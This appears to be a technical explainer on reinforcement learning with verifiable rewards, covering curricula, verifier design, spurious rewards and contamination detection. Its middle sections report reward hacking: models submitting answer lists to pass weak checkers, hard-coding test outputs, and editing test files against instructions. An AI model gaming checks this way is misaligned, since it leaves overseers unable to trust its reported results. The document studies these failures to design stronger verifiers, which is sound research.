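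Adding networks with five branches of five points solved the problem. Adding networks with five branches of only two points did not, because the destination was next to the centre and the model could look it up in the list of links. Adding networks with two branches of five points also failed, because the model learned to try only two branches before answering. In both failed runs, training reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model had learned only the easy half of the mixture. Mixing all four kinds of network worked, so a developer may not need to know in advance which kind will help.

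Qu and colleagues are less hopeful about mixing easier problems with hard ones. They combined 256 mathematics problems that their model had failed in all 128 attempts with 256 that it solved about 30% of the time. Compared with training on the hard problems alone, pass@32 on those problems rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. They attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving performance on problems that already earn rewards and holds back progress on the rest. In a smaller experiment that paired one hard problem with one easy one, a closely related easy problem helped slightly, while an unrelated one slowed learning a lot.

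The studies mostly agree once we account for how closely the easier problems are related to the hard ones. The easier multiplication, equation and network problems needed the same procedure as the hard ones, with fewer steps, while the easier mathematics problems that Qu and colleagues used often needed a different one. Sun and colleagues also found that relatedness mattered within Manufactoria. Practice on REGEX problems, which involve matching patterns, prepared the model for HAS, but practice on equally difficult problems about comparing binary numbers did not.

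### Giving the model part of a solution

When no suitable easier problems exist, a developer can make the hard ones easier. Qu and colleagues add the opening of a human-written solution to the prompt, choosing the shortest opening that leads to at least one success. They train on equal numbers of problems with and without this help. This made about 13% more of the hard problems solvable within eight attempts than training on any of the mixtures of easy and hard problems did. Entropy bonuses and rewards based on pass@k did not make more hard problems solvable.

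Help on these problems has to stop well short of giving the answer. In a simulation from *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), ordinary GRPO scored 0.0% on hard problems, while a method that gave adaptive hints reached 99.5%. When the model could see the full explanation during training, it copied the answer, and its accuracy fell to 1%, the level of chance, once the explanation was removed.

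Another option is to reverse the problems. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* replaced a number in each hard question with an unknown, supplied the original answer, and asked for the missing number. Training on the reversed problems gave 68.4% accuracy on MATH500 and 26.5% on MinervaMath, compared with 65.0% and 15.8% for training on the original hard problems.

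### Choosing between filtering, mixing, partial credit and staged rewards

Filtering by success rate takes the least compute when the aim is general improvement. In the same difficulty study, training on easy and medium problems together beat training on the full dataset. But filtering can discard problems the model could have learned. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, it has an 85% chance of failing all of eight attempts, but only an 8% chance of failing all of 128. It makes sense to use more attempts before discarding a problem and to retest discarded problems later, since the model may have improved.

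If the goal is to solve the hard problems, mixing in easier ones is usually the better choice, as long as they need the same method and there are no large gaps in difficulty. The main risks are interference from unrelated problems and shortcuts that work only on the easy ones. Developers should plot the success rate separately for each difficulty level, because an average reward of 0.5 may mean that the model has mastered half the mixture and learned nothing about the rest.

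Partial credit suits programming, where tests can easily measure progress, but it can reward programs that contain no useful method. If rejection is the correct output for half of a Manufactoria problem's tests, a factory that rejects every robot gets a reward of 0.5 without reading the tape. Partial credit should therefore rarely be the final reward, and progress should be judged by the share of fully correct programs.

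Giving partial credit first and all-or-nothing reward afterwards avoids making partial success the final goal. This can help even when the model already succeeds occasionally, as on REGEX, where a 100-step warm-up made later training faster and steadier. The risk is that training may continue for a long time without success. On a harder problem family, PREPEND, the partial reward rose a little and levelled off, and no program ever passed every test. Sun and colleagues needed about three days on 16 H100 processors for 1,000 steps, so 450 steps without improvement use more than 500 processor-hours.

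An ordinary reward chart doesn't help much in deciding whether to keep training. Success rates of 0.01% and 0.5% both look like zero on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%, but in the Manufactoria setup the first gives one group with a success about every 13 steps, and the second gives nearly four per step. A developer should plot the number of groups that contain both successes and failures, and read some of the successful rollouts. A rising count of sound solutions is a reason to continue. If that count stays at zero, or the successes are mostly bare answers, the problems or the reward need to change.

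## Writing a checker that a list of answers cannot pass

A list of answers earns a reward only if the verifier accepts it, so a developer can stop this lookup behaviour by rewriting the verifier. This usually takes less work than collecting new problems or preparing a better starting model.

### Renaming the trains

In the two-train puzzle from the first section, train0 (red car) goes east and train1 (blue car) goes west. The verifier runs the response as a small program. Comparing it with a reference answer would reject some correct responses, because the rule that separates the trains can be written in many ways.

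Extensional checking runs the response on the trains in the puzzle and accepts it if every label is correct. Isomorphic checking, the renaming test, runs the same response after giving every train and car a new name but leaving properties such as colour unchanged.

Let *B* be the facts about the trains, *E*⁺ the eastbound trains, *E*⁻ the westbound trains and *H* the response. *H* passes extensional checking if *B* and *H* together imply that every train in *E*⁺ is eastbound and do not imply this for any train in *E*⁻. Isomorphic checking keeps *H* unchanged but applies the same condition to φ(*B*), φ(*E*⁺) and φ(*E*⁻), where φ replaces the old names with new ones. Helff and colleagues count a response as a shortcut if it passes extensional checking but fails isomorphic checking.

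The table below adds a stricter test that runs the response on new trains. The hidden rule is that trains with a red car go east.

| Response | Original names | New names | New trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A train goes east if it has a red car | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Train0 goes east | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| A train goes east if it has car0 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| A train goes east if it has no blue car | Pass | Pass | Fail |

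Listing only the eastbound trains is enough to pass extensional checking, because the verifier treats every other train as westbound.

The "no blue car" rule fails on a new train whose only car is green. The failure could be an honest mistake, since two trains are too few to settle the rule, but a model could exploit the same gap by describing each eastbound train by the colours and lengths of all its cars and joining the descriptions with "or". The resulting rule would still be a list, but it would survive renaming because it contains no names.

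### Shortcuts in released models

The puzzles come from a generator that Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) describe in *SLR*. The generator picks a hidden rule, then creates random trains and uses the rule to label them until it has enough going in each direction. The puzzles get harder over 20 levels, with more trains, more properties and longer rules. The test set has 50 puzzles per level, or 1,000 in all, grouped into basic, easy, medium and hard tiers. The prompt asks for the shortest correct rule of the form "a train is eastbound if...", so a bare list of answers also fails to follow the instructions.

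Helff and colleagues gave each model one attempt per puzzle. The table's last column adds the shortcuts to the genuine rules, which gives the score that extensional checking alone would have produced.

| Model | Genuine rules | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Score under extensional checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8% | 4 | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 79.5% | 83 | 88% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 67.8% | 32 | 71% |
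| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 54.8% | 0 | 55% |
| GPT-5 nano | 47.0% | 368 | 84% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 45.0% | 0 | 45% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 38.5% | 13 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 41.2% | 0 | 41% |

With extensional checking, GPT-5 nano would rank above GPT-5, although it found genuine rules for little more than half as many puzzles. On the hard tier, GPT-5 nano found genuine rules for 3% of the puzzles and submitted shortcuts for 74%.

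The medium and hard tiers account for 82 of the 83 shortcuts from GPT-5 mini at high effort and 331 of the 368 from GPT-5 nano. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo-3 32B and GPT-4.5 each solved only 2% of the hard puzzles and neither ever submitted a list.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR. None of the models that they classify as trained without it, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral family, produced any. OLMo-3.1, which had the same training setup as OLMo-3 but longer RLVR, produced 13 shortcuts, while OLMo-3 produced none. This comparison is useful because the OLMo developers publish their methods, but 13 cases from one pair of models is thin evidence. For the closed models, Helff and colleagues had to presume how the companies trained them.

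Later results make a general link between RLVR and shortcuts less convincing. AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, from the same research group, covers 56 combinations of model and effort setting, and 30 of them show no shortcuts. Those 30 include reasoning models such as GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which found genuine rules for 81% of the puzzles. All seven combinations with more than 13 shortcuts use OpenAI models. The shortcuts may therefore come from particular training tasks or verifiers, which outsiders can't inspect.

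The leaderboard only partly supports the finding that more reasoning effort brings more shortcuts. As effort rose from low to medium to high, GPT-5 mini's shortcuts went from 0 to 32 to 83, but GPT-5 nano's went from 70 to 368 to 325, and those of the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B went from 4 to 57 to 11. Between medium and high effort, the share of medium-tier puzzles that GPT-OSS solved also rose from 26% to 58%. Extra reasoning may first help a model find the list of answers and then, if it is capable enough, find the rule.

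### The same model with two verifiers

The best evidence that the verifier matters comes from a training experiment. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, which had not yet undergone RLVR, on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. The only difference was that one copy's reward came from extensional checking and the other's from isomorphic checking.

In the run with extensional checking, the researchers also measured the reward that isomorphic checking would have given. The two rewards rose together until about step 250. After that, the extensional reward kept climbing while the isomorphic reward levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. If every rollout earned either 10 or 0, about 35% would have been shortcuts by then. In the run with isomorphic checking, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

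Under GRPO, the shortcut spreads once it appears. On a hard puzzle, a list of answers always passes while an attempted rule usually fails, so the lists in a group get positive advantages and most of the attempted rules get negative ones. Isomorphic checking gives the lists no reward, so GRPO does not reinforce them.

This is direct evidence of cause and effect, which comparing released models can't provide. But it covers one small model and one kind of puzzle, and Helff and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for mathematics or other reasoning tasks.

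### Right totals without the right method

A verifier can also be too weak because it checks only a small part of the answer. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two tasks with well-known algorithms and varied what the verifier checked.

In activity scheduling, the model gets a list of activities with start and end times and must choose as many as possible without overlaps. The standard algorithm sorts them by end time, then goes down the list and takes each activity that starts after the last chosen one has ended. Here is one of their examples, already sorted:

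| Activity | Start | End | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 04:48 | 06:14 | Take |
| 1 | 06:09 | 07:24 | Skip, overlaps with 5 |
| 2 | 07:13 | 08:23 | Take |
| 3 | 07:29 | 09:28 | Skip, overlaps with 2 |
| 4 | 08:24 | 10:18 | Take |

The best schedule is 5, 2, 4, and its size is 3. A verifier that checks only the size is easy to pass by guessing, because the problems have at most 16 activities. A set of 16 activities has 65,535 non-empty subsets, so a guess is far less likely to pass if the verifier checks the schedule itself. Every problem had exactly one best schedule, and the test problems had different numbers of activities from the training problems.

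Alam and Rastogi sampled 256 responses to each test problem and took the most common answer:

| Reward | Right size | Right schedule |
|---|---|---|
| No RLVR | 24% | 0.4% |
| Right size | 68% | 34% |
| Exact schedule | 74% | 72% |
| Share of the schedule right from the start, with a small penalty for wrong length | 75% | 71% |

Checking only the size still taught the model something about scheduling, since the share of correct schedules rose from almost nothing to a third. Checking the schedule doubled that share and slightly improved the sizes too.

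The other task was to find the longest increasing subsequence, the longest set of rising numbers you can pick from a list without changing their order. In 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, it is 335, 452, 606, with length 3. When the reward depended only on the length, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates and gave bare answers. It got more lengths right than before but remained poor at naming the numbers in the subsequence. Rewarding the sequence raised the share of correct sequences from about 8% to 40–42%.

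Alam and Rastogi conclude that the model had learned heuristics, such as estimating the length from the general shape of the list. They trained a statistical model to predict the language model's answers from features of each list, such as its range, its number of rising steps and the results of simple approximate methods. These features explained 74% of the variation in answers after length-only training and none before training.

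The bare answers and wrong sequences are better evidence of heuristics than that statistic is. Some of the approximate methods come close to the true length, so the features would also predict the answers of a model that ran the correct algorithm. The features explained even more of the variation (78% and 84%) for the two models trained on sequences, which were better at the task.

Rewarding the appearance of reasoning did not help. Alam and Rastogi gave a small bonus for including a reasoning section, and the responses stayed long. Nearly all of them contained Python code, up from 35% before training, but the model never worked through the code to get its answer. Its accuracy was about the same as without the bonus.

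Rewarding only one step of the algorithm was worse. When the verifier checked only whether the model had sorted the activities by end time, the model submitted the sorted list as its schedule, and accuracy fell to almost zero. The model could still recover if the researchers switched to rewarding the right size after 10 updates, but after 30 it could not improve even on the training problems.

Even the models trained on exact schedules wrote the activities in exactly the right order only about 2% of the time. This test was strict, since one misplaced activity counted as a failure even though a small sorting mistake need not spoil a schedule. But the large gap between 2% and 72% suggests that the written sorting step was not producing the schedule. A correct schedule is therefore good evidence that a model has a useful method, but not that it follows the textbook one. The study covers two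 tasks, with a smaller check on a Llama model that showed similar trends.

### Programs that fit only their tests

In programming, the equivalent of a list of answers is a program with the expected test outputs written into it. Such programs are hard to count on ordinary problems because correct programs pass the same tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing a test so that it contradicts the task description, for example by requiring a prime-number checker to reject 7. A program that follows the description then fails, so a pass can only come from cheating.

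When one expected result was wrong, GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the tasks based on self-contained programming problems and 76% of those based on repairs to real software projects. When the tests for the repairs contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%.

These figures include every form of cheating. On repairs with one wrong test, OpenAI's models mostly wrote special cases for the tests, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the test files, although the instructions forbade it. The figures also cover only tasks with faulty tests, so they do not measure how often a model cheats when it could succeed honestly.

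Agents cheated more on easier tasks, unlike in the train puzzles. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent working on a difficult repair may need to understand the project even to find a shortcut. A model needs no such understanding to list the eastbound trains.

Newer models still do this. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a cheating rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, or 20.0% with a prompt that discouraged cheating. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (September 2026) described hard-coded solutions as a common way for AI agents to cheat. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models on a wider range of tasks and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased how often they exploited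 flaws in their instructions or scoring.

Changing the prompt can greatly reduce cheating. On self-contained problems with contradictory tests, telling GPT-5 to stop and explain any faulty test reduced its cheating from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time with the same instruction. On software repairs, letting the agent end the task and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%. These measures help when someone is using a finished model, but during training a cheating program that passes still earns the full reward, so the verifier has to change as well.

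### Design rules and their costs

A program can pass fixed tests, such as Lambert's three for Fibonacci numbers, by storing their outputs. A better verifier picks new inputs at random for every rollout and compares the program's outputs with those of a trusted solution. If a program is right on a share *q* of the possible inputs, it passes *m* random tests with probability *q*^*m*. A program that is right on 90% of inputs passes 20 tests 12% of the time and 50 tests 0.5% of the time. One that is right on 99% still passes 50 tests 61% of the time, so rare but important cases need their own tests.

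The main drawback is the need for a trusted solution, which exists for Fibonacci numbers but often not for repairs to a large software project. Without one, a developer can at least hide the tests from the model. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks, probably because the tests contain details that the description leaves out. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance, but it only stopped the model from editing the tests, not from cheating in other ways. Hidden tests that never change are also risky in long training runs, because the model can gradually learn from its rewards which outputs pass.

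**The verifier can rename whatever has an arbitrary name.** This takes almost no extra compute, since it only has to execute the same response again. The developer must decide which names are arbitrary, because renaming "red" would make a correct rule fail. The new names should also be random. AIML-TUDA's public tool turns train0 into iso_t0, which is fine for testing a finished model, but a model in training could in principle learn to list both names.

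Renaming works only when the verifier can run the response again, as it can with a rule or a program. If the response is just the answer to one sum, such as 834, the verifier has nothing to run on a different sum. Where possible, it is better to ask for a program that adds any two numbers. Otherwise, the developer has to rely on testing the model with changed problems after training.

**The verifier should check something that only a good method is likely to produce.** For scheduling, this means checking the schedule as well as its size. If a problem has several best schedules, the verifier should accept any of them by checking for overlaps and comparing the size with the known maximum. This makes the reward sparser, because the model will find a full schedule by luck much less often than it will guess the right number. An intermediate step should never be the whole reward, as the sorting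 experiment shows. Giving a bonus for including working also does not make the working useful.

A second language model can judge the method when no program can, but it also makes errors. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) cites evidence that programs with fixed rules tend to reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, while models acting as judges can be gamed. Every added check can also reject good work, which training then discourages. Before a training run, a developer should test the verifier on several correct responses written in different ways, as well as on a bare list of answers and a hard-coded program.

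**A developer can run a weak and a strict verifier side by side.** The strict one should set the reward if it is reliable and fast enough. If it is too slow, running it on a sample of rollouts can show whether the two scores are separating. The train puzzles come with both verifiers, according to AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*. The 7-billion-weight runs used 64 H100 processors for about 48 hours, and a developer watching both rewards could have stopped the extensional run soon after the halfway point.

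## Telling new skill from answers seen before the reinforcement learning

Even a verifier that no list of answers can pass will accept a correct answer that the model remembers from pretraining. Training with a reward that contains no information about the answers can help reveal such memories. If the score still rises, the model must already have had some way to score higher.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under several different rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH500.

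| Reward | What earns a 1 | MATH500 gain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The right answer | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 points |
| Wrong answer | The most common answer, on problems where it is wrong | 24.1 points |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

A reward unrelated to correctness, such as the coin toss, is a spurious reward. It is hard to explain why such rewards work. Random rewards should have no net effect even when most of the rewarded attempts are right, because GRPO scores each rollout against its group's average, and most of the penalised attempts would be right too.

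Other models responded differently. The ordinary Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with every reward except the random one. OLMo2-7B, which started at 9.0%, improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which started at 36.8%, improved only with the more informative rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains also depended on the age of the test. On AIME 2024, its score rose by 10.2 points with random rewards and by 15.3 with rewards for correct answers. On AIME 2025, which was written after the model's training data ended, rewards for correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

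### Completing problems from their first half

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had seen the older tests, so they ran the truncated-question test from the first section on whole benchmarks. The table shows how often each model wrote the rest of a problem word for word when given the first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
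| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is very strong evidence that MATH500 was in Qwen's pretraining data. MinervaMath's low rate shows that older tests are not always contaminated, at least not word for word.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. That is higher than the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues measured on the complete problems, partly because Wu and colleagues left out Qwen's official chat template, and using that template lowers the scores of Qwen base models. On LiveMathBench, the model's accuracy on truncated problems was only 2.0%.

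Completing a partial problem is stronger evidence of memorization when more of the text is missing, because a short ending is sometimes easy to guess. Given 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and Llama completed three, although the problems could not have been in either model's pretraining data. Given only 40%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completed 39.2% of the MATH500 problems, which is much harder to explain without memorization.

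### Random rewards on new calculations

To test the rewards on problems that no model could have memorised, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions. The resulting collection, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems of each length from 1 to 20 steps. The problems combine whole numbers from 0 to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes.

The answers often have many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never be earned. Wu and colleagues used a graded one instead. If *a* is the model's answer and *b* the right one, the reward is

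*r* = 1 − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*| / (|*b*| + ε), 1),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the right answer is 834, then 834.2 earns about 0.90, 840 earns about 0.50 and 0 earns nothing.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, in one experiment with 5-step calculations and in another with 10-step ones. With correct rewards, its score rose steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most a small gain on 5-step problems, which faded on 10-step ones. Inverted rewards, given only for wrong answers, quickly ruined performance. Llama also did best with correct rewards but never passed the best of its own 16 attempts from before the training.

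Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than Qwen's mathematical strength, explains the spurious gains on MATH500. The experiment does show that random rewards can't generally replace correct ones. But besides being new, RandomCalculation differs from MATH500 in testing long decimal arithmetic, where knowing which theorem to use helps little. Its scores also reflect how close an answer is, as well as whether it is correct.

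They also measured how much wording the responses from before and after training shared, on a scale from 0 to 1. With random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH500 and 0.25 on both sets of calculations. This fits the idea that the model was repeating remembered solutions, although solutions to familiar kinds of problems might also change less than long calculations do.

### Format, habits and clipping

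**Format.** Some of the gain may come from learning to present answers properly. In the one-example study, a reward for any readable answer produced most of the improvement. In the post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's group reports that an irrelevant prompt, without any training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat ordinary prompting. A gain from format doesn't rule out memory, because a better prompt can also make a stored answer easier to retrieve.

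Shao and colleagues favour a different explanation, which is that training made the model write code more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH500 responses, although it had no way to run the code. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%.

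Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, which could help explain why the two model families respond so differently to spurious rewards. But code is only part of the explanation. When Shao and colleagues gave no reward to responses containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, while the wrong-answer reward still produced its full gain on MATH500.

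Clipping in GRPO limits how far a token's probability can move in one round of updates, usually to 20% either way. Once the probability has risen past that limit, further rewards have no effect, but penalties can still lower it. The reverse is true once it has fallen past the limit.

With random rewards, the other pushes cancel and only these corrections remain. A token with a probability of 50% can hit both limits, at 60% and 40%. A token at 85% can't reach its upper limit, which would be 102%, so it can only be corrected upwards. Random rewards could therefore make likely tokens even more likely. Wu and colleagues apply this to contamination, where clipping strengthens the remembered answer if it is already the most likely one.

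Shao and colleagues found no reliable gain over 650 steps when they removed clipping, but some runs improved by chance. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) prove limits on the effect of clipping and conclude that it is too small to teach the model anything useful. They argue that clipping makes responses less varied, but that this alone does not make them more accurate.

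Chen, Li and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to an accurate model because it produces fewer wrong answers to reinforce. They report gains for Llama and QwQ models too, including some distilled models (trained on another model's output), which counts against an explanation specific to Qwen. But they worked mainly with MATH500, so their results can't replace a test on new problems. They also cite an objection by Oertell and colleagues, who attribute the reported gains to quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation. In Oertell and colleagues' own runs, random rewards sometimes made models worse.

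### What happens on unseen problems

The explanations make different predictions about random rewards on problems that the model has never seen:

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | No gain | Mostly true for Qwen on RandomCalculation, false for OLMo 2 on generated arithmetic |
| Format | A gain that stops once answers are readable, and that a better prompt also brings | A small gain on 5-step calculations, fading at 10 steps |
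| A habit such as writing code | A gain wherever the habit helps | Tested mostly on public contests |
| Clipping | A gain only with clipping, where the likeliest response is right | Disputed even on MATH500 |
| A strong model | A gain if the model is already fairly accurate | Cannot explain why two OLMo 2 checkpoints learn differently from the same rollouts |

The OLMo 2 results come from *Probe with Participation Trophies*, which applied random rewards to saved copies of the model from different points in its training. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards did little. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones stayed weak. Once mid-training began (a late stage that uses selected, higher-quality data), random rewards sometimes produced large gains on arithmetic problems, and remembered answers cannot explain those gains because the problems were newly generated.

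One experiment trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from just after mid-training began, on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. When the rollouts came from the mid-training checkpoint, that checkpoint improved by 13.7 points on average and the pretraining checkpoint by 2.9. Both were trained on the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so something about the models themselves caused the gap.

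Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs when the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but no evaluation exceeded 23% when the whole prompt was random. The instruction seems to bring out a way of working that training can strengthen even without a problem to solve.

These results are less dramatic on average. With rollouts from the first checkpoint, one run of the second checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the mean gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points. Random rewards push different runs in different directions, so the best run is a poor guide to a typical one. The problems may also have been new only in their details. *OLMo-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo 2's mid-training data contained a large amount of curated mathematics, including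 GSM8K, a collection of school problems.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in RLVR rewards, considers the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Qwen2.5-Math's contamination with MATH500 and its sensitivity to prompts are both well established, but no study has measured how much of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards comes from each. Random rewards can bring out an ability the model already had as well as a stored answer, so a gain from them does not prove memorisation. It shows that the score can rise without the model learning anything from the answers.

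### When the test problems are in the RLVR data

A test problem can also leak into the RLVR training set itself. The usual detectors, which look for unusually probable text, then find little, and a comparison with supervised training shows why. For a problem *q* with a written solution *s*, supervised training changes the weights in the direction

∇ log *p*(*s* | *q*),

which makes that solution more likely. RLVR uses

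*A* × ∇ log *p*(*y* | *q*),

where *y* is the model's own rollout and *A* its advantage. This may increase the probability of a solution quite different from *s*, or make a wrong one less likely.

*From Representation to Readout* (2026) shows the effect in a small experiment with Qwen2-7B. The 640 training problems included 64 from MATH500, and another 64 from MATH500 were held out. Before training, accuracy on the two sets was nearly equal, at 14.1% and 13.2%. After training, it was 17.0% on the trained problems and 8.8% on the held-out ones, a gap of 8.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 15.9). Yet detectors based on probability still had little evidence of which problems had been used in training.

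Researchers usually score detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random training problem above a random unseen one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. An auditor who wants to accuse a developer also needs the false-positive rate, the share of unseen problems that the detector flags as seen.

### Three ways to detect the leak

Self-Critique is the method from Tao and colleagues that asks a model for a second, different solution. It does not compare the words of the two solutions. At each token it calculates the entropy,

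*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

over the possible next tokens, which is high when the model is undecided. It then measures how similar the two sequences of entropies are and lowers the score if their lengths differ. High similarity counts as evidence of training. The auditor needs token probabilities but not the model's weights, and the top three probabilities at each step are nearly enough.

Tao and colleagues planted known problems in RLVR training sets to test whether detectors could identify them. Their detector, Self-Critique, had an average AUC of 0.70 for a Qwen model and 0.64 for a DeepSeek one, while three standard probability-based detectors averaged between 0.42 and 0.53. Some tests were very small. Each AIME contest had only 15 problems in training and 15 held out, so an AUC of 0.72 has a margin of error of nearly 0.2 either way. Self-Critique also worked better on GSM8K problems that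 showed fewer signs of pretraining contamination, so it is likely to be weakest on old public tests, where an auditor may need it most.

*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) examines the model's internal activations. It blanks out key information in a problem and in several similar problems. At every layer, it then measures how far the activations move, whether they move in the same direction as those of the similar problems, and how much they vary when the blanked problem is reworded. If the results differ greatly from the pattern for problems known to be absent from the training data, that counts as evidence that the model was trained on the problem.

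The results varied a lot between three released models:

| Model | Self-Critique AUC | LaRA AUC | Trained problems LaRA finds at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus | 0.70 | 0.63 | 19% |
| LIMR | 0.44 | 0.80 | 46% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 4% |

Self-Critique did worse than guessing on two of the three. LaRA also made mistakes, such as flagging an AIME 2026 geometry problem that was not in training. All the untrained problems came from that contest, while the trained ones came from other collections, so a detector could score well partly by detecting a problem's source or style. With only 30 untrained problems per model, a 5% false-positive rate means one or two false alarms, which makes the last column very uncertain.

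The third method, Divergence-in-Behavior Auditing (or Attack), compares the finished model with its checkpoint from before RLVR. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, sample many responses from both and measure two changes, in the success rate on the problem and in the probabilities of the responses. This follows the GRPO update, which weights each token by

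*A* + β(*p*_before / *p*_now − 1).

The first term depends on reward, and the second, with strength β, pulls the model back towards its starting behaviour.

The method reached an AUC of about 0.8. At a threshold that flags only one untrained problem in 1,000, it found roughly ten times as many trained problems as methods adapted from earlier stages. To get these results, the auditor needs the earlier checkpoint, a working verifier and some labelled examples from the same kind of data. With carefully chosen public examples instead, AUC could still exceed 0.7. Detection is weak on problems that the model always solved before RLVR, but this matters less because the model learns almost nothing from them under GRPO.

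### Why a flagged problem is weak evidence

Shi and colleagues tested 18 detectors on OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They compared texts the model had trained on with texts it hadn't, matching them closely in wording and, where they could, in quality and date. Self-Critique averaged an AUC of 0.47 on the later stages of training, slightly below chance. The best detectors averaged only 0.68 over all stages, and one of them just compares the model's probability for a text with how well the text compresses. Without this matching, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, sometimes rising and sometimes falling. High scores on unmatched data, including LaRA's, may therefore be unreliable.

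The more effective probability-based detectors averaged a surprisingly high 0.90 on the GSM8K problems in the RLVR data. But they may not have detected RLVR, because mid-training had already trained the model to reproduce GSM8K's text.

When leaks are rare, even a decent detector wrongly flags many clean problems. Suppose 25 problems in a 500-problem test leaked. A detector that matched LaRA's best result, catching 46% of leaked problems while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones, would flag about 12 leaked problems and 24 clean ones. An auditor can use such a list to choose problems for closer checking, but not to remove the flagged problems and trust the score on the rest.

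### A procedure for checking a gain

Detectors are most useful when nobody will disclose the training data. Someone who can run the model before and after RLVR has better options:

1. **Truncate the test problems.** Give the pre-RLVR model the first 60% and then the first 40% of each problem, without a chat template, and count exact completions. Do the same with a test newer than the model to see how often it guesses. A high rate on the old test alone is good evidence of contamination. A low rate is weaker evidence that the test is clean, because the model may have seen the problems in other words.

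2. **Use problems newer than the model.** Test both checkpoints on the same new problems, so that a difference in difficulty between old and new tests does not matter. The problems must be newer than the RLVR data as well as the pretraining data. A single AIME contest is small, so it helps to combine several.

3. **Generate more problems.** These are cheap and can be as numerous as necessary, but they should need the same skills as the original test. A gain on long sums says little about geometry. Changing the numbers in existing problems is another option. Record the share of readable answers separately, and try several prompts on the untrained model, so that better formatting does not pass for better mathematics.

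4. **Train a second model family.** If a method works only on Qwen, it may depend on something in Qwen's pretraining. OLMo is a good choice because anyone can search its training data for the test problems. Failure on a second family does not prove that the first gain was memory, since the second model may lack a skill that the method needs.

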